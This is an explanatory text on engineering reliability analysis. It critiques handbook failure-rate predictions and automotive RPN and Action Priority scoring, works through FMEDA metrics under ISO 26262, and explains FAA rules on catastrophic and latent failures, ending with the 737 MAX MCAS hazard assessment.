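The critique by Peter and colleagues is an appendix to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report prompted by American defence systems that often reached the field without having demonstrated adequate reliability. The three authors signed the appendix themselves, so it is not the verdict of the Council's panel. They collected comparisons between handbook predictions and results, usually stated as the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is 1/λ when the failure rate is constant. One set comes from a 1987 test of radios from nine competing suppliers to the US military:

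| Supplier | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

Suppliers D and E had identical predictions, but D's radio lasted 12 times as long between failures. The best radio, from F, was predicted to come fourth. The predicted order partly matched the observed order, with a rank correlation that works out at about 0.54 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). With only nine radios, though, chance could easily produce a correlation that high. A buyer who relied on the predictions would have chosen I, a good radio, but might have made the serious mistake of ranking E above C.

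Peter and colleagues also report a 2013 study in which Army analysts gathered predictions and results for a range of defence systems. Every prediction was too optimistic, by factors from 1.2 to 218, and the analysts concluded that the predictions could not be used to compare systems.

For other electronics, the error often went the other way. Of 14 products in another of the appendix's tables, mostly computer and aircraft equipment, 12 lasted longer than predicted, one of them 12.2 times as long. The worst lasted 0.54 times as long as predicted. (Peter and colleagues claim in their text that office workstations and servers lasted three orders of magnitude longer than predicted, but their table gives factors of 11.8 and 7.5.) Engineers cannot correct the handbook by multiplying every rate by the same factor, because some of its predictions are too high and others too low.

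Some of the gap arises because the handbook's predictions cover only failures of parts, while test results also include failures caused by bad design, poor manufacturing and software. Two surveys from the 1990s found that parts caused only 22% and 16% of the failures in electronic systems. At those shares, even a perfect prediction of part failures would overstate the MTBF of the whole system by a factor of about five or six. That could explain many of the moderate errors, but not the factor of 218 or the products that did better than predicted.

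Peter and colleagues favour physics of failure, but they concede that engineers often don't know exactly how a product will be used, and that it is hard to combine many separate mechanisms into one estimate for a complex system. Their tables compare handbook predictions with field results but include no such comparison for physics of failure, so their case for it is more tentative than their strong case against the handbook.

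Official support for the handbook faded long ago, but engineers kept using it. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995) states on its cover that it is for guidance only and must not be cited as a requirement. By 2011 an Army regulation banned it from documents inviting companies to bid. In a 2008 survey by a US Navy centre, 80% of respondents said they still used it. Army analysts put this down partly to familiarity and partly to the convenience of a tool that requires no further engineering expertise.

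### How accurate the rates need to be

In the handbook's 1991 edition, the Department of Defense warned against assuming that a prediction represents the reliability users will see in the field. It still considered predictions useful for comparing designs and finding the parts most likely to fail, because neither task requires the predicted reliability to match what users see.

The radio test counts against this defence because the predictions were bad at comparing designs. But it was a hard test, since the nine radios came from nine companies, which presumably differed in design skill and factories as well as parts. When an engineer compares two versions of one circuit board from one factory, most of these factors stay the same, so the handbook's errors are more likely to cancel out.

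A better defence of FMEA is that most of it does not use failure rates. The Department of Defense made the criticality analysis a separate task that a customer could leave out. An analyst who knows only that the diver's valve can stick closed, and that the diver may drown, has reason to propose a second air supply whether the valve fails once in 500,000 hours or once in 5,000.

Even in the criticality analysis, an error in a part's failure rate doesn't change how that part's modes rank against each other. All three modes of the valve share the same λ and t, so the leak's criticality number will be 2.5 times that of the valve stuck open, whatever the value of λ. An error in λ matters when the analyst compares the valve with another part. If the valve's true rate is 100 times the estimate, the valve may be ranked far down the list when it belongs at the top. But when analysts can only guess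 β to within a factor of ten, a very precise λ would add little.

Rough failure rates are not good enough when an engineer has to show that a product stays below a fixed numerical limit, as carmakers do with their hardware fault metrics. An error that wouldn't change a ranking can still determine whether the design passes.

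## Ranking failures and limiting hardware faults: cars

Carmakers score failure modes to decide which to fix first. For decades they ranked them by the *risk priority number* (RPN), which is easy to calculate but mathematically unsound. For electronics whose failure could hurt someone, they also use failure rates to check that the hardware stays within fixed limits.

### Three scores and their product

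A team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. The severity score, S, rises with the harm the failure does. The occurrence score, O, rises with how often the team expects the cause to arise. The detection score, D, rises with the chance that tests and inspections will miss the problem, so a high detection score is bad. The RPN is the product:

RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000. On an older severity scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a customer would probably not notice a failure scored 1, one scored 4 to 6 causes discomfort or annoyance, and one scored 7 or 8 can leave the product inoperable. A severity score of 10 can mean that the failure endangers someone without warning, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022).

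A carmaker's detection score rates how likely the carmaker is to find a problem before the car reaches a customer, whereas the military worksheet recorded how the crew would notice a failure in use. A worn part that squeals for weeks before it breaks can still get a 10 if no laboratory or factory test would have caught the flaw.

Suppose a joint in the steering column can separate, so that the driver cannot steer. The severity is 10, but the design is well proven and the factory measures every joint, so the team scores occurrence and detection at 2 each, for an RPN of 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. The same car has a door seal that sometimes whistles on the motorway. The team scores its severity at 4 and its occurrence and detection at 5 each, for an RPN of 100. If the team works down the list from the highest RPN, it will deal with the door seal before the steering joint.

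A single number is attractive because an FMEA can have hundreds of rows. Some customers required suppliers to act on every failure above a set RPN, which Barsalou advises against. With a limit of 100, the supplier would have to work on the door seal but not on the steering joint. It could also lower the seal's RPN to 80 without changing the door, by arguing that the detection score should be 4.

### Why the multiplication fails

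The standard critique of RPN prioritization is Bowles's *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2003). Bowles objected that the method treats ranks as quantities, leaves gaps in the RPN scale, and gives the same RPN to very different failures, and that small changes in the scores have uneven effects on the RPN.

The most fundamental problem is that the scores are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is two and a half times as bad. A committee could relabel the top score 30 instead of 10 without changing the order of severity. The steering joint's RPN would then be 30 × 2 × 2 = 120, and it would outrank the door seal, so which failure comes first depends on labels the committee could have chosen differently. The military's criticality number avoids this problem because it multiplies probabilities,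 a failure rate and a time, all of which have a true zero and fixed units.

Ranks can badly distort frequencies. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) uses a hospital pharmacy scale that scores a yearly failure 1, a monthly one 2, a weekly one 3, a daily one 4 and an hourly one 5. When a yearly failure becomes monthly, it happens 12 times as often and its RPN doubles, but when a daily failure becomes hourly, it happens 24 times as often and its RPN rises by only a quarter.

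In summarizing Bowles's argument, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs. No RPN can be a multiple of 11, because no score is. There are large gaps at the top of the scale, where the three highest values are 1,000, 900 and 810. By contrast, 24 different combinations produce an RPN of 60, and another 24 produce 120.

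The statistician Wheeler called the RPN "nonsense squared". *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) examines the 15 combinations of ratings that produce 360, a higher score than 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations. One (10 × 9 × 4) describes a dangerous failure that occurs without warning in about one car in three, and that engineers have a moderately high chance of catching during design. Another (4 × 9 × 10) describes an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch during design.

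Multiplying also causes the uneven reaction to small changes. Scores of 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 (in the order severity, occurrence, detection) both give 192. If the severity of each failure rises by one point, the RPNs become 256 and 216. The RPN rises more for the failure that is only an annoyance than for the one that was already severe.

Defenders of the RPN reply that no competent team uses it alone. One reader of Wheeler's article pointed out that books on FMEA tell teams to deal with any threat to life, however low the other two scores are. A team following this rule would deal with the steering joint, but only by ignoring the RPN for the failures that matter most.

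Wheeler proposed writing the scores side by side instead of multiplying them. With scores from 1 to 5, a failure rated 5 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 1 for detection becomes 521, and the team sorts the codes from highest to lowest. Each of the 125 combinations has its own code, and severity always comes first. Another reader asked whether 811 should outrank 799 on a scale that goes up to 9. The code 811 describes a very rare failure that tests are almost sure to catch, while 799 describes one that is nearly as severe, very common and almost impossible to catch, so putting 811 first seems wrong too.

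### The 2019 handbook

Suppliers had a more practical complaint. American carmakers expected an FMEA that followed the AIAG's manual, German ones expected the VDA's, and the two manuals had different scoring tables. A supplier to both could end up writing two analyses of the same part. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a paper from the German association's quality centre, the two organisations set out to align the tables and then decided to align the rest of the method as well. Their joint handbook of 2019 divides an FMEA into seven steps, which the maker of the steering column could follow like this:

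1. **Planning and preparation.** The team decides what is inside the analysis and what is outside. It also looks for a *baseline FMEA*, an earlier analysis of a similar product that it can adapt.
2. **Structure analysis.** The team draws how the product divides into parts. The joint belongs to the steering column and contains a clamping bolt.
3. **Function analysis.** The team writes down what each part has to do. The joint has to carry the driver's turning force to the wheels without slipping.
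4. **Failure analysis.** The team links failures across three levels: the bolt works loose (the cause), the joint comes apart (the failure mode), and the driver cannot steer (the effect).
5. **Risk analysis.** The team lists the precautions it already has or plans, scores severity, occurrence and detection, and looks up how urgently the failure needs attention.
6. **Optimisation.** The team chooses improvements, gives each one a responsible person and a deadline, and later confirms that it worked.
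7. **Documentation of results.** The team reports what it did about the risks and how well that worked.

An analyst trained on the military standard would recognise most of this. The three linked levels in step 4 are the old indenture levels, and engineers had drawn block diagrams for decades. The bigger change is in step 5, where the handbook replaces the RPN with *Action Priority* (AP).

### Action Priority

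To find the Action Priority, the team looks up its three scores in a table instead of multiplying them. The table assigns High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 combinations. AIAG and VDA (2019) say they gave severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. For a High priority, the team must improve the design or its controls, or write down a strong justification for leaving them alone. It should do the same for a Medium priority, but doesn't have to for a Low one.

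Barsalou compares two failures that both have an RPN of 120. The first, with scores of 10, 6 and 2, threatens life, while the second, with scores of 2, 6 and 10, is almost unnoticeable. The table rates the first High and the second Low.

The steering joint and the door seal are less flattering to the new method:

| Failure | S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering joint comes apart | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Low |
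| Door seal whistles | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | Low |
| Steering joint, with a poor inspection | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 | High |
| Door seal, with a poor test | 4 | 5 | 7 | 140 | Medium |

With the original scores, the table rates both failures Low, so the whistle no longer outranks the steering but ties with it. If the detection score for the factory's inspection of the joint worsens from 2 to 7, the joint becomes High, while a door seal with an equally poor test becomes only Medium, even though the two RPNs are the same.

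A Low rating for a failure that can kill is defensible if the failure is rare and the inspection catches it. But the team that scores rarity and detection also wants to finish the FMEA. A car supplier can leave such a failure at Low without the justification that the Department of Defense required, although it may choose to do more.

Action Priority also does not measure how large a risk is. Two failures rated High may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a team with 40 High failures still has to decide which to address first.

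Barsalou tested whether the new method would save work by simulating 10,000 random combinations of scores. A company that used to act on every RPN of 100 or more would have the same number of required actions if it now acted on every High and Medium rating. The number would fall only if it acted on High ratings alone. Real teams may see a different result because their scores are not random. One of Wheeler's readers observed that people avoid both ends of the scale.

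The AIAG and the VDA corrected the English edition of the handbook in June 2020. The ten-page list of corrections, AIAG (2020), changed the description of a detection score of 7, among other things. No second edition seems to have followed. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a standard for cars, added Action Priority, but companies that follow it may still use the RPN.

### Whether two teams agree

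A better table cannot help much if the scores depend on who is in the room. The best-known test comes from medicine. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team included several professions and carried out its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

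| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total RPN | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

Each team missed about two-thirds of the failures that the other found. The second team's total RPN was almost four times as high as the first's, and the teams disagreed on the five worst failures. A hospital would have spent its money differently depending on which team's list it followed.

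The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Team 2 found 17 of Team 1's 50 failures, or 34%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 were also 34% of the total. That puts the total at about 147, of which the two teams together found 83. This method, which biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Both teams probably found the obvious ones, so the real total could be higher. It could also be lower if the teams described some of the same failures in different words.

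Shebl and colleagues later compared the two analyses with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which were the most common kind of incident in the reports and which neither team had thought of. The teams also expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents expected most of them to recur about once a year. This difference is weaker evidence against the teams than the missed doses are, because hospital staff do not report every mistake.

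The Sri Lankan pharmacy study found similar disagreement over scores. Anjalee and colleagues divided 13 pharmacists from one hospital into two teams, and the same researcher guided both through five two-hour meetings. The highest possible RPN was 100. One team gave 36 to the risk of copying a wrong dose onto a label, and the other gave 6. For counting out the wrong number of pills, the RPNs were 40 and 16. It is unclear how far the teams agreed on the failures themselves, because the text reports that 69 of 90 failure modes were common to both, but the table lists only 24 shared ones.

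Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that a single team can rank the same failures differently depending on whether its members average their individual scores or discuss them until they agree. They preferred discussion because it reveals why members disagree.

All of these studies come from hospitals and pharmacies, so the problem may be smaller for cars. Two teams of engineers who start from the same drawings and parts list would at least examine the same items, whereas a nurse's work has no such list. Engineers also often have test results and warranty records for the occurrence score. But when a design is new, they score from judgement too, and none of these studies shows that they would agree much better.

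The disagreement is less damaging if a company treats the teams' lists as suggestions instead of a ranking. Together, the two English teams found 83 distinct failures, 33 more than either found alone. That is a fair argument for using a second team on a dangerous product, but a second team is expensive. Westgard quotes an average of 96 staff hours for a hospital FMEA.

### Counting the faults that escape detection

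The 2019 handbook also has a supplement, *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response*, for systems that monitor themselves while the customer is driving (AIAG, 2019). The team asks how often a fault will arise on the road and whether the car or its driver will notice in time to prevent harm, and still answers with scores. For electronics that could cause serious injuries, engineers then calculate with failure rates in a *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis* (FMEDA).

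As in the military's criticality analysis, the engineer divides each part's failure rate among its failure modes. The extra step is to estimate the *diagnostic coverage* of each dangerous mode, which is the share of its failures that a safety mechanism detects or controls in the running car. If a dangerous mode has failure rate λ and diagnostic coverage DC, its failures go undetected and uncontrolled at a rate of λ × (1 − DC).

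Carmakers use FMEDA to meet ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers first give each hazard an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could keep control. Level D is the strictest. Two of its targets for hardware are:

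- The *single-point fault metric* must be at least 99%. This is the share of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware that does not lead directly to the hazard, either because the failures are harmless on their own or because a safety mechanism catches them.
- Random hardware failures must cause the hazard less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers often write this as 10 FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours.

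A system exactly at the hourly limit would produce the hazard about four times a year in a fleet of a million cars that each run 400 hours a year.

A voltage regulator makes a manageable example. Embedded Computing Design's *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs Part 2* (2026) gives figures for a small chip from Analog Devices that supplies other electronics with a steady 3.3 volts. Its silicon has a failure rate of 7.15 FIT and its package 0.39 FIT, for a total of 7.54 FIT. Multiplying these rates by the published share of each failure mode gives:

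| What happens to the output | Failure rate (FIT) |
|---|---|
| Off, or stuck near zero | 2.20 |
| Stuck near the input voltage | 1.80 |
| Higher than it should be | 0.88 |
| Lower than it should be | 0.67 |
| Oscillates outside its limits | 0.07 |
| Slow start, small oscillation or no effect | 1.92 |

Suppose the chip powers a processor that controls electric power steering. If the power disappears, the motor stops assisting and the driver has to steer unaided, which the engineers have shown to be safe in this car. If the voltage is wrong but not zero, the processor might turn the wheels by itself. The failures in four rows of the table are therefore dangerous, and their rates add up to 1.80 + 0.88 + 0.67 + 0.07 = 3.42 FIT.

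Treating the regulator as if it were the whole system keeps the calculation short. Without any monitoring, the single-point fault metric is

1 − 3.42 / 7.54 = 54.6%

which is far below 99%. The engineers add a circuit that measures the voltage and switches the motor off when it is wrong. If the circuit catches 90% of the dangerous failures, 0.342 FIT gets through and the metric rises to 95.5%, still not enough. If it catches 99%, only 0.034 FIT gets through and the metric is 99.5%. The regulator passes once the coverage reaches about 97.8%.

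Without monitoring, the regulator meets the hourly target, since 3.42 FIT is less than 10, and fails only the single-point fault metric. An engineer could meet the hourly target on paper by using optimistic failure rates, without adding any protection. But if every rate is too low by the same factor, the single-point fault metric does not change, because the factor cancels out. To improve that metric, the engineer has to catch more of the dangerous failures or design them out.

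The hourly target has no such protection. If engineers estimate a whole steering system at 2 FIT and every failure rate is ten times too low, the true figure is 20 FIT, twice the limit. This is the method's weak point, because predicted and observed failure rates can differ so much. The regulator's maker offers rates from three prediction methods, and Embedded Computing Design advises engineers to use one throughout the analysis, which makes the parts comparable but doesn't ensure that the total is correct.

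The share of failures assigned to each failure mode is also partly judgement. The chip's maker derived the shares for the silicon from the area and complexity of its circuits and from its engineers' experience. Moving a few percentage points from "off" to "stuck near the input voltage" would make the chip look more dangerous without changing its total failure rate. Diagnostic coverage can be just as uncertain, and that uncertainty matters more as coverage approaches 100%. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles the rate of failures that the diagnostics miss.

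The monitoring circuit can also fail while the regulator is healthy, which is a latent failure. ISO 26262 has a separate *latent-fault metric* for these failures, with a target of at least 90% for level D. A designer can often meet that target by making the car test the circuit at every start, much like the check on the patrol boat's oil-pressure sensor.

None of these calculations includes software errors. A programming error is present in every car from the day it leaves the factory and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise, so engineers cannot sensibly give it an hourly failure rate as they do for a chip. ISO 26262 addresses such errors by setting requirements for how engineers develop and check their work. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that occur when the electronics have not failed, such as when a camera misidentifies a shadow as an obstacle.

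## No single failure may be catastrophic: aircraft

Airliner makers also have to keep the probability of dangerous failures below numerical limits. In addition, aviation regulators ban designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

The American version of the ban is in section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers nearly every system on a large passenger aircraft, from the autopilot to the coffee makers. Its current text comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in August of that year. The FAA's companion document, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which engineers cite as AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply, but manufacturers may propose others.

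### Five severity classes

Aviation engineers rate the severity of *failure conditions*. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it and is caused by one or more failures or errors. An airliner's thrust reversers slow it down after landing by redirecting air from the engines forwards. If a reverser opens in flight, that is a failure condition. A broken lock and a leaking valve are failure modes that could contribute to it.

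The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives each a limit, stated as an average probability per hour of flight:

| Class | Worst effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots, or discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the pilots, possibly with injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
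| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The regulation states these limits in words, and only the guidance gives numbers. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion hours, a given catastrophic failure condition has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

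### Where the billion hours come from

The figure goes back to the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA's account, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they set a target of less than one such accident in ten million hours for all of Concorde's systems together. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

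10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was assumed rather than counted. If each aircraft did have 100, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of accidents across the fleet of 1,000 would be nine. The FAA says the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed to meet them have proved acceptably safe in service.

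Manufacturers cannot check the 10⁻⁹ figure by testing, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead multiply the probabilities of separate failures, which also multiplies any errors in those probabilities. If two failures are each ten times as likely as the engineers think, the combination is a hundred times as likely. Predicted failure rates for military electronics have been wrong by much more than a factor of ten, so a calculated 10⁻⁹ is by itself weak evidence that the true probability is that low.

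The guidance allows a calculated probability of up to three times the limit to count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because data on parts are rarely precise enough to distinguish the two. But the FAA does not accept the calculation as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure condition can happen.

### The ban and its exceptions

Aircraft engineers have to assume that any one part may fail during any flight, however unlikely the failure, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. If only one lock keeps a thrust reverser shut, and an open reverser would bring the aircraft down, the design is unacceptable even if the lock fails only once in ten billion hours.

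The ban on catastrophic single failures is older than the 10⁻⁹ probability limit. The original Concorde standard set no probability for an individual catastrophic failure condition, because it had already ruled out single failures as a cause. American manufacturers followed the ban for years before the FAA wrote it explicitly into section 25.1309 in 2024.

There is a narrow exception for failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen. An engineer might argue, for example, that a short circuit inside a five-volt sensor with no other power source cannot produce 100 volts. The FAA wants the case to be obvious to any knowledgeable, experienced person, and forbids manufacturers to argue it from probabilities, such as by calculating that a rod breaks once in a trillion hours. For most metal parts in a system, showing that the part resists fatigue and tolerates damage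 is also not enough, because it could break for another reason.

A manufacturer can also argue that a failure would be catastrophic only in conditions that are extremely remote. A third group of failures is exempt from the ban and covered by separate rules. One rule allows a single brake failure to at most double the stopping distance. Others cover jammed flight controls, engine rotors that burst through their casings, and propeller blades that fly off.

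### FMEA between functions and fault trees

Most manufacturers organise this work with ARP4761A, a recommended practice from SAE. It places FMEA in the middle of a longer process that begins with the aircraft's functions.

Engineers start with a *functional hazard assessment*. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems should do, ask how each function could go wrong, and assign each failure a severity class based on its effects. They can decide that a thrust reverser opening in flight would be catastrophic even if they don't yet know what parts it will contain. The class determines how much analysis they must do. A good service record on similar equipment is usually enough for a major failure condition, but a catastrophic one normally needs a detailed safety analysis.

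The engineers next examine a proposed design in a preliminary safety assessment. They can draw a fault tree with "reverser opens in flight" at the top, and see whether any single failure could cause it and how reliable each part would need to be. Once the parts have been designed, an FMEA supplies the failure modes and rates for the bottom of the tree. The engineers can then recalculate the tree for the final design and check how the systems affect each other across the whole aircraft.

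The FAA warns that analysts who work up from the parts typically list only the dominant failure modes, such as "loss of command signal". Such a list is not enough to prove that no single failure is catastrophic. For example, a wire might short intermittently in a way that the detection circuit misses. An engineer working down a fault tree can see which wires would matter most and check those for obscure failures.

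The FAA considers an exhaustive FMEA of every component in a microchip-based system infeasible, so engineers often do a functional FMEA of a whole box instead. They can make up for the lost detail by assuming the worst. For example, if the reverser's control box fails once in a million hours, they can treat every failure as a command to open the reverser. These calculations don't cover software errors, as is also the case in cars. Aircraft manufacturers address those errors through development assurance, which means showing that the development process was rigorous enough.

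### Failures that wait

Suppose a valve and a mechanical lock keep the reverser shut in flight. The valve holds back the hydraulic pressure that would push the reverser open. If the valve opens by accident, the lock holds and a warning light comes on for the pilots. The valve's opening is an *active failure*. If the lock jams open instead, nothing happens, because there is no pressure for it to resist. The jam is a *latent failure*.

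Suppose the lock jams open at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and mechanics check it every 100 hours. Just before a check, the probability that it has jammed is

10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³

which just meets the FAA's limit of 1/1000 on the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time. Just after a check the probability is close to zero, so the average over the whole interval is half of 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the valve opens by accident at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the reverser will open in flight at an average rate of

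5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is half the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. (The FAA's own example uses the full 10⁻³ and arrives at 10⁻⁹.)

The result depends heavily on how often mechanics check the lock. If they checked it every 1,000 hours instead, the average rate would rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit, even though no part had become less reliable. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to include checks like this in the aircraft's mandatory maintenance instructions when the safety case depends on them.

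A manufacturer must first try to eliminate the latent failure, for instance by adding a sensor that warns the pilots when the lock is open. If that is impractical, an automatic test before the first flight of the day would limit the exposure to one day's flying. The FAA regards scheduled checks by mechanics at long intervals as a poor substitute for either.

An average can also hide a dangerous aircraft. Passengers whose aircraft has a jammed lock are flying with a risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 2,000 times the average. Before 2024, American regulations did not prevent a manufacturer from certifying a design that left an aircraft one failure away from disaster in this way. The revised section 25.1309 adds three conditions for pairs of failures that would be catastrophic together, if one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight:

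- The manufacturer has to show that further protection is impractical.
- Once the latent failure has happened, the active failures that could complete the accident must together have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The latent failures that could combine with any one active failure must have a total probability of no more than 1/1000.

The FAA illustrates the effect with an imaginary system. In one pair of failures, the latent failure has a probability of 4/1000 and the active failure a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their product is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below 10⁻⁹, but the pair is unacceptable because up to one aircraft in 250 could be flying with the hidden fault. In another pair, the latent failure has a probability of only 10⁻⁵, but the active failure occurs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The product is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but this pair is also unacceptable, because an aircraft with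 the hidden fault would have too little protection left. All seven combinations of failures in the example add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so a manufacturer who looked only at the total would have approved the system.

The new conditions probably changed little in practice. European regulators had introduced similar ones in January 2020, and American manufacturers that sell aircraft in Europe already had to meet them. The FAA gave this as a reason for expecting the rule to cost manufacturers almost nothing.

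### When one cause defeats both protections

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the lock and the valve fail independently. Suppose the wires that release the lock and open the valve run through the same bundle. If the insulation wears through, a live wire could touch both and deploy the reverser.

If this happens in only one of every 100 accidental valve openings, its rate is

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

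That is 20 times the calculated rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and ten times the limit. Checking the lock more often would not help, because the lock works until the wires touch.

The design would also break the ban on single failures. The FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that the failures are independent. The engineers would have to fix the wiring, for example by routing the wires separately, even if the short circuit were a thousand times rarer.

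Aviation engineers look for such common causes in three ways. In a *zonal safety analysis*, they examine everything installed in one part of the aircraft, to find equipment that could damage its neighbours. In a *particular risk analysis*, they take one outside event, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or a fire, and trace everything it could disable. In a *common mode analysis*, they check whether supposedly independent protections share a weakness, such as the same design error or the same mistake by a mechanic.

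The FAA's list of possible common causes includes the failure of a sensor that supplies data to several systems. Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents began with a false reading from such a sensor.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. During development, Boeing found that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Among other changes, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

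The most useful official account of the safety analysis of MCAS is *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

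On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20° higher than the right one from the start of the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. The pilots appear to have switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as Boeing's procedure required, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The flight data suggest that the motor was back on shortly before the crash. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more, and all 157 people on board died.

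Boeing had considered unwanted stabiliser movement by MCAS in its functional hazard assessment, and classed it as "major" within the normal range of flight. It reasoned that pilots would notice the nose dropping, the control forces increasing or the trim wheel turning beside them. They would then pull back, correct the stabiliser and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On these assumptions, the failure would add to the pilots' workload but would not cause an accident.

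Because Boeing classed the failure as major, the ban on single failures did not apply, and Boeing could let one sensor activate MCAS. A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the same design would have been unacceptable however rarely the sensor failed. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft, it listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

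Boeing had tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have done and watched how the pilots responded, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that caused the failure. In the real aircraft, that reading also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude instruments disagreed. The pilots in the accidents therefore had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single one tested, and some of the warnings pointed to a different fault.

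The error was therefore in the functional hazard assessment, which comes before any fault tree or failure rate. Boeing's engineers started with the malfunction, "MCAS moves the stabiliser when it should not", and tested how pilots responded to it, regardless of the cause. An analyst filling in a complete FMEA row for the angle-of-attack sensor would have had to list the stick shaker, the conflicting instruments and the MCAS movement together as effects of one failure. The NTSB found that the stabiliser safety assessment it reviewed did not include the extra warnings. From such a list, Boeing would have known what to include in the simulator tests, though not how pilots would react.

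Boeing was asking pilots to be extremely reliable. If a sensor gives a false high reading at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure condition, pilots can fail to cope only once in 10,000 times for the resulting accidents to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour. A few simulator sessions could not establish such a low failure rate, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors at all.

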